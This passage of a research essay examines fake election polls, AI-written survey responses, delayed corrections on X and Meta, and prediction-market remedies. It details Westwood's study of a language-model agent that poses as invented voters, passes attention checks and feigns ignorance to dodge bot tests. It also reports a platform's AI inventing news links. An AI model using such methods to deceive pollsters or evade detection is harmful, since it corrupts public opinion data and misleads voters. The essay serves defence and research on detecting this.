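By the same reasoning, the retained share of a fake poll's influence should be greater where genuine polls are scarce. Like "who was driving?", "who is ahead?" is still an open question after the false answer is withdrawn. If five other polls exist, readers can go back to those. In a primary for a minor office, where the fake was the only published poll, readers may keep relying on it because they have no other answer. Fake pollsters also have the best chance of going unnoticed in such races.

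The effect of a correction is easier to measure on a number than on an impression. Nobody knows the right rating for John's likability, but an experimenter can ask people to estimate a candidate's lead in points, withdraw a poll and see how far the estimates move back. The test would be cheap to run with an invented race, but judging by Walter and Murphy's figures, it would probably overstate how well the correction works in a real one.

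## Do false polls change votes, and does knowing they are false undo it?

Prakash's polls were entirely false. AI can also falsify an honest firm's poll by posing as some of the respondents to an online questionnaire. The firm then unknowingly publishes a false result with an accurate description of its method. The check that exposed Wedgewood would probably miss this, because a program that takes a survey on the real platform gets a real interview number.

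### How a program passes for a voter

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built and tested such a program. For each run, the software invented a person with an age, race, income, level of education, home state and party, and prompted a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to answer as that person. The model kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. For example, one invented 88-year-old reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports, because hers had grown up. Additional software could type the answers into the survey page, pausing as if to read and occasionally correcting a typo.

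Polling firms screen out careless people and simple bots with *attention checks*, such as telling respondents to tick a particular box. The program attempted 20 of these checks 300 times each and passed 99.8% of the 6,000 attempts. Other tests ask for something a language model can do and most people cannot, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these requests, usually by claiming not to know. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the typing layer, so these figures measure how convincing the answers were and don't cover the mouse movements.

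When Westwood added one instruction telling the program to favour the Republican Party, the share of answers choosing the Republican in a 2028 presidential question rose from 38% to 97%. With the opposite instruction, it fell to 1%. The program's reported party membership barely changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would see nothing odd.

In a close race, few such answers would be needed to change which candidate leads a poll. A candidate with a one-point lead among 1,600 respondents is ahead by 16 people, so adding 16 fake supporters of the opponent produces a tie. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 55 and 97 would have put the false leader ahead by more than the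 margin of error.

Averaging several polls helps less against fake responses than against an invented poll. Westwood also simulated a series of ten polls of 1,500 people in which a manipulator reached only five, and found that fewer than 30 fake responses in each of those five could turn a narrow average lead into a virtual tie. Thirty fake responses shift one poll's lead by about two points, and thirty in each of the five shift the ten-poll average by about one. Each affected poll stays within normal sampling error, so an editor has no obvious outlier to delete.

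### Why it matters how a firm finds its respondents

Fake respondents first have to get into the sample. In an *opt-in panel*, anyone can sign up to take surveys for small payments. If such a panel has 100,000 members and invites 1,600 of them at random, a manipulator who wants 16 fakes in the sample needs about 1,000 accounts. Getting in is easier when a firm recruits people as they visit websites, since they may not need an account.

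An *address-based sample* starts from a list of home addresses. The firm picks some at random and writes to them, so nobody can volunteer. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), five fake accounts that each completed 200 one-dollar surveys a day on opt-in panels could earn $30,000 a month, while a cheat on Pew's own address-based panel could earn about $22. A political manipulator would not care about the money, but could not join the panel unless Pew chose them. Pew has an interest in defending its method, but Westwood also thought that address-based samples were probably immune. Face-to-face interviews are safer still, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*.

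Westwood did not test whether the program could stay on a survey panel undetected. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. The survey included five tests that people rarely fail, such as a check for inhumanly regular typing and an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people interviewed in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on the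 worst platform, which drew its respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers.

The tests caught every agent that ran on an improved version of Westwood's instructions without human help. One other agent escaped detection, but its designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so it would lose money for anyone seeking the payment. Someone trying to move a poll could get 16 such answers for about $100, but would also have to get the accounts accepted.

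Zhang and colleagues also measured how far suspected AI answers moved a survey result, and how much of the shift remained after they removed those answers. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents and 0.86 among people interviewed in person. After the researchers excluded everyone who failed a test, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85. If the in-person average is the undistorted level, the gap shrank from 1.47 to 0.37, a retained share of about 0.25. The remaining gap was not statistically significant and could reflect a real difference between the two groups. The question is also unusually well suited to revealing this distortion, since anyone who sends an AI to take a survey probably approves of doing so. Still, the result is direct evidence that a firm can remove much of an AI distortion from its data if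 it can recognise the fake answers.

### Polls with no respondents

Some companies ask a language model what people would say instead of polling them, a practice known as *silicon sampling*. In 2026 Axios reported findings about maternal health as the views of American adults. Axios later added an editor's note that the company behind the findings, Aaru, was "an AI simulation research firm" (Tangermann, *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*).

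A clearly labeled simulation is a kind of forecast, which may be good or bad. It becomes a false signal when readers take it for a count of real people. The Axios note corrected the description of the source but did not show that the findings were wrong, so a reader could reasonably still give them some weight. According to Pew Research Center, studies have found that simulated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree.

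### Do polls move voters at all?

A false poll could change whom people vote for, or whether they vote. The *bandwagon effect* is a gain in support that comes from appearing to lead. *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations* (Farjam, 2021) tested it with 1,113 Americans, who voted on how to divide $1,200 among real organisations. For example, the environmental options included Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change. Some participants saw poll results before they voted. On average, the most popular option received an extra 7% of the votes when people saw polls, under all three voting systems tested.

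An earlier online experiment cited by Farjam found no such shift when people only stated opinions. Farjam's explanation is that stating an opinion costs nothing, while these votes moved real money. But few people are as loyal to an environmental group as to a party, so 7% is probably more than a poll would add for a candidate in a general election. A primary between little-known candidates of the same party is a closer match.

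Field experiments on turnout found much less. After a Massachusetts legislative race ended in a tie and was rerun, Enos and Fowler (2014), in *Pivotality and Turnout*, told some of the voters how close it had been. This had little effect on turnout, and any effect came mostly from frequent voters. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters polls that made a race for governor look either close or one-sided. People changed their estimates of how close the race was, but turnout did not change. A much larger follow-up in the 2014 elections also found little relationship between poll closeness and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed beliefs.

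Some evidence points the other way. Hall's Free Systems essay mentions a study of Swiss referendums in which widely publicised close polls raised turnout by a few percentage points. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) also found an effect on turnout in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They argue that some earlier experiments are hard to interpret because the messages they compared differed in wording as well as in how close they made the race look.

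The voters in these experiments had little reason to doubt what they read, so a poll that voters later learn is false should not affect turnout more than this. Even a small effect matters in a close race. Crowley won Wisconsin's primary by less than half a point, and a tenth of the effect Farjam measured would be 0.7% of the vote. But the fake poll there favoured Hong, so any bandwagon effect it created was too small for her to win.

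### Laboratory elections with selected polls

*Can biased polls distort electoral results?*, by Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues, provides the best evidence on voters who know that polls mislead. They ran elections with 375 students at British universities, whose earnings depended on who won. The experiment used no AI and only genuine polls, but the researchers biased the information by choosing which polls people saw.

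Fifteen people took part in each session. In every round, a computer placed them at random on a line from 1 (left) to 15 (right). Party J's candidate stood at position 6 and party K's at position 10. The computer had also drawn a quality score $Q$ between 1 and 120 for each candidate. If a candidate at distance $d$ from a voter won, the voter earned

$$100 - 5d + Q$$

points. A voter at position 6, for example, is four steps closer to J, which is worth 20 points, so she should vote for K only if K's quality is more than 20 points higher.

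Seven of the fifteen voters knew both quality scores, and the other eight did not. Before each election, five polls each asked four randomly chosen voters how they would vote. The polls were useful to the uninformed voters because strong support for K suggested that voters who knew the scores had seen something good in K's candidate. Everyone then saw some of the polls, estimated the result and voted. Participants played three practice rounds and fifteen paid ones, so they could repeatedly compare the polls with the actual result.

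In the biased sessions, people saw only the two polls most favourable to K. This distorts the picture strongly even though the polls are real. If each of five polls samples four people from a large, evenly split electorate, the best two for K will show K at about 70% on average.

| What voters in the biased sessions knew | What voters in the comparison sessions saw | K's gain in vote share, in points | Elections K won, comparison and biased |
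|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the selection | All five polls | 16 | 60% and 80% |
| Nothing about the selection | Two polls chosen at random | 8.6 | 62% and 73% |
| The exact selection rule | All five polls | 6.1 | 57% and 64% |

K won more than half the elections even in the comparison sessions, because its candidate happened to have the higher quality in nine of the fifteen rounds.

### What knowing removed

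The experiments in the first and last rows used the same comparison, so they give the fairest estimate. Telling people the selection rule cut K's gain from 16 points to 6.1, so about 38% of the effect remained.

These were separate experiments with students at different universities, though, so what people knew may not be the only reason the results differed. The biased sessions in the first two experiments had the same design. Voters saw the two best polls for K and knew nothing about the selection. Yet by the published vote totals, K received 75% of the votes in the first experiment and 69% in the second. In one session of the first experiment, K won all fifteen elections. If we substitute the second experiment's biased sessions for the first's, K's gain over sessions with all five polls falls to about 10 points, and the share of the effect that remained when voters knew about the selection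 rises to about 0.63. Knowing seems to have removed somewhere between a third and two thirds of the effect.

The evidence that some effect remained is fairly good but not conclusive. K's vote share was higher in each of the five sessions where people knew the rule than in any of the four comparison sessions, but the difference in the number of elections K won could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). K's advantage was also small in the last five rounds. Boukouras and colleagues think this was because K's candidates were already so strong in those rounds that they had little left to gain, but people may also have been learning to discount the polls.

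Boukouras and colleagues prefer to explain this by anchoring, in which people start from the number in the polls and adjust it too little. In the sessions where people knew the selection rule, the polls they saw gave K 74.5% on average, and they expected K to get 68.7%. In the comparison sessions, the polls averaged 59.7% and people expected 60.4%. So the selection added about 15 points to the polls, and people took off only about 6. Maniadis, one of the four researchers, went further in *Do biased polls skew elections?* (2019), writing that expectations were very similar to the polls even when voters knew of the bias. The published averages show that voters did discount the polls somewhat.

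Anchoring may not fully explain the remaining influence. Even selected polls contain information, since two polls that show K at 100% are better news for K than two that show 50%. Calculating exactly how much to discount them is hard, and a sensible person might settle for a rough guess, so some of the remaining influence could be reasonable. It also did little harm. Voters' average earnings fell by about 1%, from 171.0 points to 169.2, and J's candidate lost despite having the higher quality in 4 of 75 elections, compared with none of 60 in the comparison sessions.

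Knowing the rule seems to have removed most of the wish to side with the winner. In the first experiment, informed voters voted for K against their own financial interest in 20% of their decisions, compared with 9% in the comparison sessions. When everyone knew the rule, the figure was 9% in both kinds of session. This suggests that the remaining effect came mainly from mistaken estimates by people who had to rely on the polls. Some political scientists had predicted a backlash against K once voters knew of the bias, but none appeared.

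### The missing experiment

These elections differ from the Median affair in two ways. The polls were real, so voters had to work out how much to believe them, whereas an invented poll deserves no weight and should be easier to dismiss. But the students learned about the bias before they saw any polls, much as Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers read their warnings first, so they never had to give up something they already believed.

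None of the studies cited here shows voters a poll, withdraws it and then lets them vote. The laboratory elections could be adapted to do this. One group would vote without seeing a false poll, another would see one that was never corrected, and a third would see one and then learn that it was a computer-generated fake. Some groups should vote immediately and others a week or more later, since the effects of a correction can fade.

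The main obstacle is size. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two groups' vote shares four times out of five, a simple experiment with a close vote needs roughly

$$n = \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. A 7-point bandwagon effect would take 800 people per group. If the withdrawal removed two thirds of it, detecting the remaining third would take nine times as many, or about 7,200. Estimates of the candidate's lead would be cheaper to test, but they would not show whether anyone's vote had changed.

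Economists also avoid deceiving participants, which is partly why Boukouras and colleagues selected real polls. An experimenter could instead warn participants at the outset that some polls might be invented and promise to tell them if any were, but this would put them on their guard, as suspicion did in Choo and colleagues' market experiment. A survey experiment that invents a poll and explains the deception at the end would be closer to what happened in Los Angeles. It could also show genuine poll figures to half of the people who see the withdrawal, to test whether a replacement number works better than a retraction alone.

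## Does correction arrive in time, and does it reach everyone?

In the experiments on corrected beliefs, everyone in the correction group reads the correction, usually within minutes of the falsehood. Outside the laboratory, a correction can take hours or years to appear, and many people who saw the falsehood never see the correction. So even a perfectly convincing correction would leave much of the influence in place.

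### From twenty minutes to a year and a half

The table lists eight fakes by the time between the first known false content and its public exposure.

| Fake | Time until exposure | What its makers used AI for | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon photograph, 2023 | About 20 minutes | Possibly the image | Share prices had dipped and recovered |
| United Airlines report, 2008 | 23 minutes | Nothing | The shares had lost 76% and regained part of it |
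| Median's Los Angeles poll, 2026 | 4 days | The website | Traders had bought contracts on Bass |
| Wedgewood's polls, 2026 | About 4 months | Unknown | McMorrow had left the Senate race |
| China-linked accounts on X, 2025–26 | About half a year | Comments and cartoons | Almost nobody had responded |
| Iranian fake journalists, 2025–26 | About 15 months | Editing articles, pitching to editors | Outlets had published nearly 100 articles |
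| Research 2000's polls, 2009–10 | About 18 months | Nothing | Arkansas's Senate primary was over |
| Fake think tank's "sovereignty index", 2025–26 | Up to 18 months | Social media posts | Small audiences had seen the posts |

The two fakes that lasted minutes concerned facts that someone could check immediately. Firefighters could look at the Pentagon, and United knew that it was not bankrupt. Nobody outside a polling firm knows whether it interviewed anyone, so a fake poll has no obvious person to deny it. The list leaves out fakes that nobody has caught, so the typical fake probably takes longer to detect than these cases suggest.

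The case of the polling firm Research 2000 shows how slow correction can be. Daily Kos had published the firm's polls every week for about a year and a half, and people often praised their transparency because they included detailed results for subgroups. On 6 June 2010 the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated the firm among the least accurate pollsters, and Daily Kos dropped it. At the end of the month Grebner, Weissman and Weissman, in *R2K polls*, reported that the weekly results "could not accurately describe random polls".

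The subgroup results exposed the firm. In one of the anomalies described by Research Live (2010), the figures for men and for women were either both odd or both even. In honest data, whether 43% or 44% of men like a politician has no bearing on whether the women's figure is odd or even, so the two should match about half the time. The chance of twenty matches in a row is 1 in $2^{20}$, about one in a million. This test takes almost no effort, but it needs a long series of published figures, and a faker who knows about it can defeat it with a random number generator. The firm's president, Del Ali, denied the charge "unequivocally", according to The Week's *Daily Kos polls*.

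By then, most of the periods in which the polls could do harm had ended. *The Washington Post*, CNN and *The New York Times* had also commissioned or cited Research 2000's polls. In Arkansas, they were the only public surveys of the Democratic Senate primary. The Week's *Did Daily Kos' 'bogus' polls swing elections?* quotes a Politico journalist's argument that they scared incumbents across the country and made the challenger, Bill Halter, the perceived favourite. Halter narrowly lost, so the polls may have been roughly right that the senator was vulnerable, even if nobody had conducted them properly. In California, a mistaken reading of the governor's race that drew on a Research 2000 poll became received wisdom "within 12 hours", according to *Polls apart*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from August 2009. The article attributed the mistake to a bad comparison between two firms' polls,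 and the evidence of fabrication came ten months later.

### Campaigns that AI companies exposed

Three of the campaigns in the table were discovered because OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed an address in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that portrayed Russia favourably. The index imitated an authoritative signal by looking like a summary of expert knowledge. The institute's website was registered in February 2025, and OpenAI published its findings on 25 August 2026. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site, and their posts typically got few views, so the slow detection probably did little harm.

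The Iranian campaign reached larger audiences. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, 8 October 2026) reported the campaign, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives the details. The operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI named none of the outlets, so readers cannot tell from its report which articles were part of the campaign. Most of those readers received no correction before the detection window closed.

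Slow detection does harm only if a campaign gets attention. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most of the Chinese campaigns' posts got little or no response. The publication dates also overstate how long OpenAI took to notice. Its report on the Burke Institute describes the website as it stood on 17 July, more than five weeks before publication, though the public could act only on what OpenAI published.

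### Fifteen hours on X

Corrections on social media are faster and better measured. In Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the system's first four years. One study it cites found that a note took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had usually reached 80% of its audience. Another found that only 13.5% of the helpful notes had appeared by the time posts had received half of their eventual attention.

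Someone usually spots the falsehood much earlier, so the delay on X is mostly between the first person noticing and the platform showing everyone else a correction. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of misleading posts had a reply disputing them before anyone wrote the first note. But readers have to scroll to find such replies, and the replies are an unreliable sign that a post is misleading, because posts that never received a note or a request for one also had between eight and nine on average.

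That delay has two parts, writing a note and rating it. Among health posts in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. In a later study, *Better with Experience* (2026), the first wait was six to seven hours and the second was about the same as before. The two studies used different sets of posts, so this is weak evidence of a trend. In the earlier study, 87.9% of notes never received a verdict, and in the later one only 10.1% earned a helpful rating.

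X has tried to shorten the writing stage with AI. Since September 2025 it has let outside programs propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in about a year. Their own program wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, the program was first 60% of the time.

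They do not report how much sooner readers see a note. The program finds posts through lists that X compiles from users' requests and questions. Half the posts on the broadest list were more than three hours old when they appeared on it. On the narrowest list, which has the posts with the strongest demand for a note, the median age was about ten hours. AI can draft a note in seconds, but people still decide which notes appear. A note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify, and more than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer. In a separate field test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that among notes rated helpful, those by their AI writer took a median of 7.4 hours to earn that rating, against 5.9 hours for human notes, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

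### What a late note achieves

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of how much effect a correction loses by arriving late. They followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which eventually displayed one. They compared each of these 6,757 with a "synthetic control", an average of posts that never got a note, weighted to match the post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. The difference between the two after that moment estimates the note's effect.

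| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of activity that was still to come when the note arrived. For reposts this is 11.6/46.1, or about a quarter, so three quarters of the reposting happened before any reader saw a correction. For views the share is about 41%. A note twice as effective would have cut lifetime reposts by about 23%, and so would the same note arriving when half of the reposts were still to come.

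The average post had 2.73 million views, and about 1.02 million of them, or 37%, came after the note appeared. That share is an upper limit on the note's reach, because some of those viewers will not have read it. Slaughter and colleagues also counted only posts where a note succeeded, about one in six of those with a proposed note.

Political posts fare worse, because the rating rule requires agreement between people who are least likely to agree about them. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the researcher Renée DiResta describes a rumour from June 2026 that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. Volunteers wrote about fifty notes against it, and X displayed none of them. In October the ratings company NewsGuard checked posts making false claims about the midterm elections and found notes on only 13 of them,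 leaving 93.1% without any, as The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports. The rule that guards against partisan notes therefore slows correction in the area where fake polls circulate.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a similar system on both in the United States, where it ended its professional fact-checking programme in 2025. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) quotes the company's figures: 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 published notes, and more than 200 million Americans who saw a note in July. The last figure does not show what share of the people who saw a falsehood also saw its correction. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on 3% of a set of false Instagram posts that one fact-checking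 website had debunked.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how reach and persuasiveness combine. Suppose a correction reaches a share $c$ of the people who saw a fake and leaves them with a retained share $r$ of its influence, while everyone else keeps all of it. The average influence left is

$$I = cr + (1-c) = 1 - c(1-r)$$

If the correction reaches 30% of people and leaves them with 40% of the original influence ($r = 0.4$), the average influence remaining across everyone is 82%. If it persuaded those people completely ($r = 0$), the average would fall only to 70%. Doubling the reach to 60% without making the correction more persuasive would lower the average to 64%.

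These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured $c$ and $r$ together for an AI-made fake, but they are plausible. A retained share of 0.4 is close to what the deepfake and economics experiments found. For reach, the 37% of views that came after a note appeared is a high estimate for posts on X. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries*, a survey from the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that on average fewer than half of the people who had seen a rumour had also seen its fact-check.

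The formula may be too optimistic because it assumes that corrections reach a typical sample of those who were misled. *Trust the crowd* cites an analysis of more than 7 million Twitter users in the United States and India. In that analysis, fact-checks reached mainly the heaviest users, and people who followed partisan news outlets were less likely to follow fact-checkers. If the people most influenced by a fake are the hardest to reach, more of its influence survives than the formula implies.

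It also covers only opinions. Let $a$ be the share of decisions that people made before the correction came and cannot take back. The share of the fake's influence on decisions that remains is then

$$1 - (1-a)\,c\,(1-r)$$

| Correction | Influence left on opinions | Influence left on decisions, if half came first |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 30%, leaves 40% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Reaches 30%, persuades completely | 0.70 | 0.85 |
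| Reaches 60%, leaves 40% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Reaches 60%, persuades completely | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Even the best correction in the table leaves 70% of the effect on decisions. If the ordinary correction in the first row came after only a tenth of the decisions, the share remaining would fall from 0.91 to 0.84, a slightly larger drop than perfect persuasion would achieve. A faster correction would also reduce the number of people who saw the fake, which the formula ignores. In Wisconsin's primary, all the voters' decisions came before the correction ($a = 1$).

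### Copies that nobody corrects

A correction usually appears beside the original falsehood, while copies elsewhere keep circulating. Polymarket's betting pages carry AI-written timelines that explain why a price moved. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded the timelines for all 152 markets that had one and at least $1 million at stake, more than 65,000 entries in total. It found 353 links to Associated Press articles that the agency confirmed do not exist, according to CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026). Almost a third of the markets had at least one of these links.

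One entry falsely announced that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. An entry dated six weeks later described a fundraising shortfall in her campaign and a 40% fall in her price, and included another dead link. If the software wrote the entries on the dates they carry, the false announcement stayed up for at least six weeks, and the software then added to it. This is direct evidence that AI-made errors can persist beside market prices, but not yet evidence that they distorted those prices, because the Tow Center did not measure whether any entry moved a price.

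Ordinary corrections cannot reach such entries. The Associated Press cannot retract an article it never published. Another entry shown to traders cited the *Financial Times* as reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, when the newspaper had written only that the two were "edging closer" to one. The link led to a site in a pro-Russian network. A correction by the *Financial Times* to its own article would not have changed the entry. A small notice under the timelines labels them experimental and AI-generated, but a similar disclaimer had no detectable effect in the experiment with ChatGPT's economics article.

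The betting companies' social media posts raise the same problem. In February 2026, Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* reported that Polymarket had posted a misleading claim that deportations would cost Minnesota a seat in Congress. Polymarket deleted the post, but the Department of Homeland Security had already amplified it. Deletion can also make correction harder. Peoples and colleagues report that Bass's campaign removed its post about the Median poll, and that Median shut down its website within days of posting its retraction there. Both steps stopped new readers from finding the fake, but they also removed the two places where earlier readers were most likely to look for a correction.

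Medicine has the best records of how copies of a finding persist after its retraction, though these cases don't involve AI. A fraudulent trial can distort a meta-analysis much as a fake poll distorts a polling average. Retraction itself is slow, taking an average of about two and a half years after publication for the 15,461 retracted articles in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025).

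*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) started from 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 reviews that had pooled them with other results. The researchers could recalculate 3,902 of the meta-analyses. Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the result in 8.4% of them and changed its statistical significance in 16.0%, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Sixty-eight distorted reviews were used in 157 clinical guideline documents. Only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction, and the rest still contain all of whatever distortion the trial caused.

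Most conclusions held after the retracted trials were removed. A smaller study by Graña Possamai and colleagues, summarised by the French research centre CRESS, looked at 50 reviews in leading medical journals. In 96% of 166 recalculated meta-analyses, the new estimate stayed within the original margin of error. But 19% of the estimates changed by at least half, and in 14% of the reviews the summary would have needed a different clinical interpretation. Three quarters of the reviews came out before the retractions, so their authors could not have known and would have had to be told later.

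An editor can delete a fake poll from a polling average, but nobody has a list of all the articles, fundraising emails and AI-written summaries that repeated a Wedgewood figure.

### Remedies and the window each one shortens

Vetting polls before listing them works before either window opens, because readers never see the fakes that a list's editor rejects. Vetting kept Median out of three major databases with a few emails. It failed with Wedgewood, which answered the editors' questions, and asking for more disclosure would not have stopped Research 2000, which disclosed a great deal. "This is an industry built on trust," Radcliffe told the Associated Press. Checking a firm's raw data is a stronger test but costs more, about $900 in Wedgewood's case, and strict checks delay honest newcomers. Each organization also sets its own rules. The Associated Press requires evidence of transparency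 and sound methods before it reports any poll, while the *California Post* published Median's figures without such evidence.

In a Free Systems essay, Hall proposes a liquidity floor for betting odds. Broadcasters would report a price only if the market had enough orders to make the price expensive to move. This would protect viewers but not traders. The thin market on Bass would presumably have fallen below the floor. Broadcasters would also lose the odds for most local races, which have the fewest polls. The evidence for a floor is indirect. On Manifold, shocks faded faster in busier markets. A floor would still let through wrong odds from busy markets, such as those on Pratt.

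Hall also suggests that broadcasters show time-weighted or volume-weighted prices instead of the latest trade. With an hourly average, a 10-cent spike lasting nine seconds would add only 0.025 cents to the displayed price. The same average would not remove the effect of a poll that fooled traders for four days, and it would show only half of a genuine 10-cent rise after thirty minutes. Weighting by volume is riskier in a thin market. If 1,000 contracts change hands at 60 cents during an hour and a manipulator buys another 1,000 at 70 cents in a single minute, the volume-weighted price is 65 cents and the time-weighted price is about 60.2. Polymarket has settled its five-minute Bitcoin contracts on a 60-second average since August 2026, and the suspicious trading at the end of those contracts stopped. This is good evidence that averaging helps with bets that settle at a fixed moment, but it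 does not show that averages on television would change what viewers believe.

Trading halts give a correction time to spread before more people trade on false information. After a sudden, unexplained price move, an exchange would stop trading and then reopen with a *call auction*, which collects orders for a while and fills them all at one price. NASDAQ's halt in United's shares in 2008 let the company's denial reach everyone, and the shares reopened more than $3 higher. It is hard to decide how large a price move should trigger a halt. In 2024 the Biden–Trump debate and the attempt to assassinate Trump each moved the price of a contract on Trump by about 11 cents, while the price of a contract on Bass rose by about two cents on Kalshi within fifteen minutes of the Median poll. A 10-cent trigger would have halted trading after both real events but not after the fake poll. A halt on Kalshi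 would also leave people free to trade on Polymarket. Hall suggests that platforms consider halts and better monitoring of coordinated accounts, but he cites no test of either in election markets.

Notifying the people who saw a fake would raise $c$. Judging by the model, this would help more than a better-written correction. An exchange knows which accounts bought Bass contracts after the false poll, and a social network knows which accounts it showed a post to, so the messages would cost very little. They would have to go to everyone who saw the post, not only those who responded to it. In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, the average post with a note had 2.73 million views but only about 18,000 likes, replies and reposts combined, less than 1% of the views. Sending notices to everyone would draw attention to the fake among people who had scrolled past it, and could add to their distrust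 of real polls. No experiment described here has tested such notices on people who saw a false poll or price. They would also miss people who heard about Bass's lead on local radio. Only the station could reach them, by broadcasting a correction to those listening that day.
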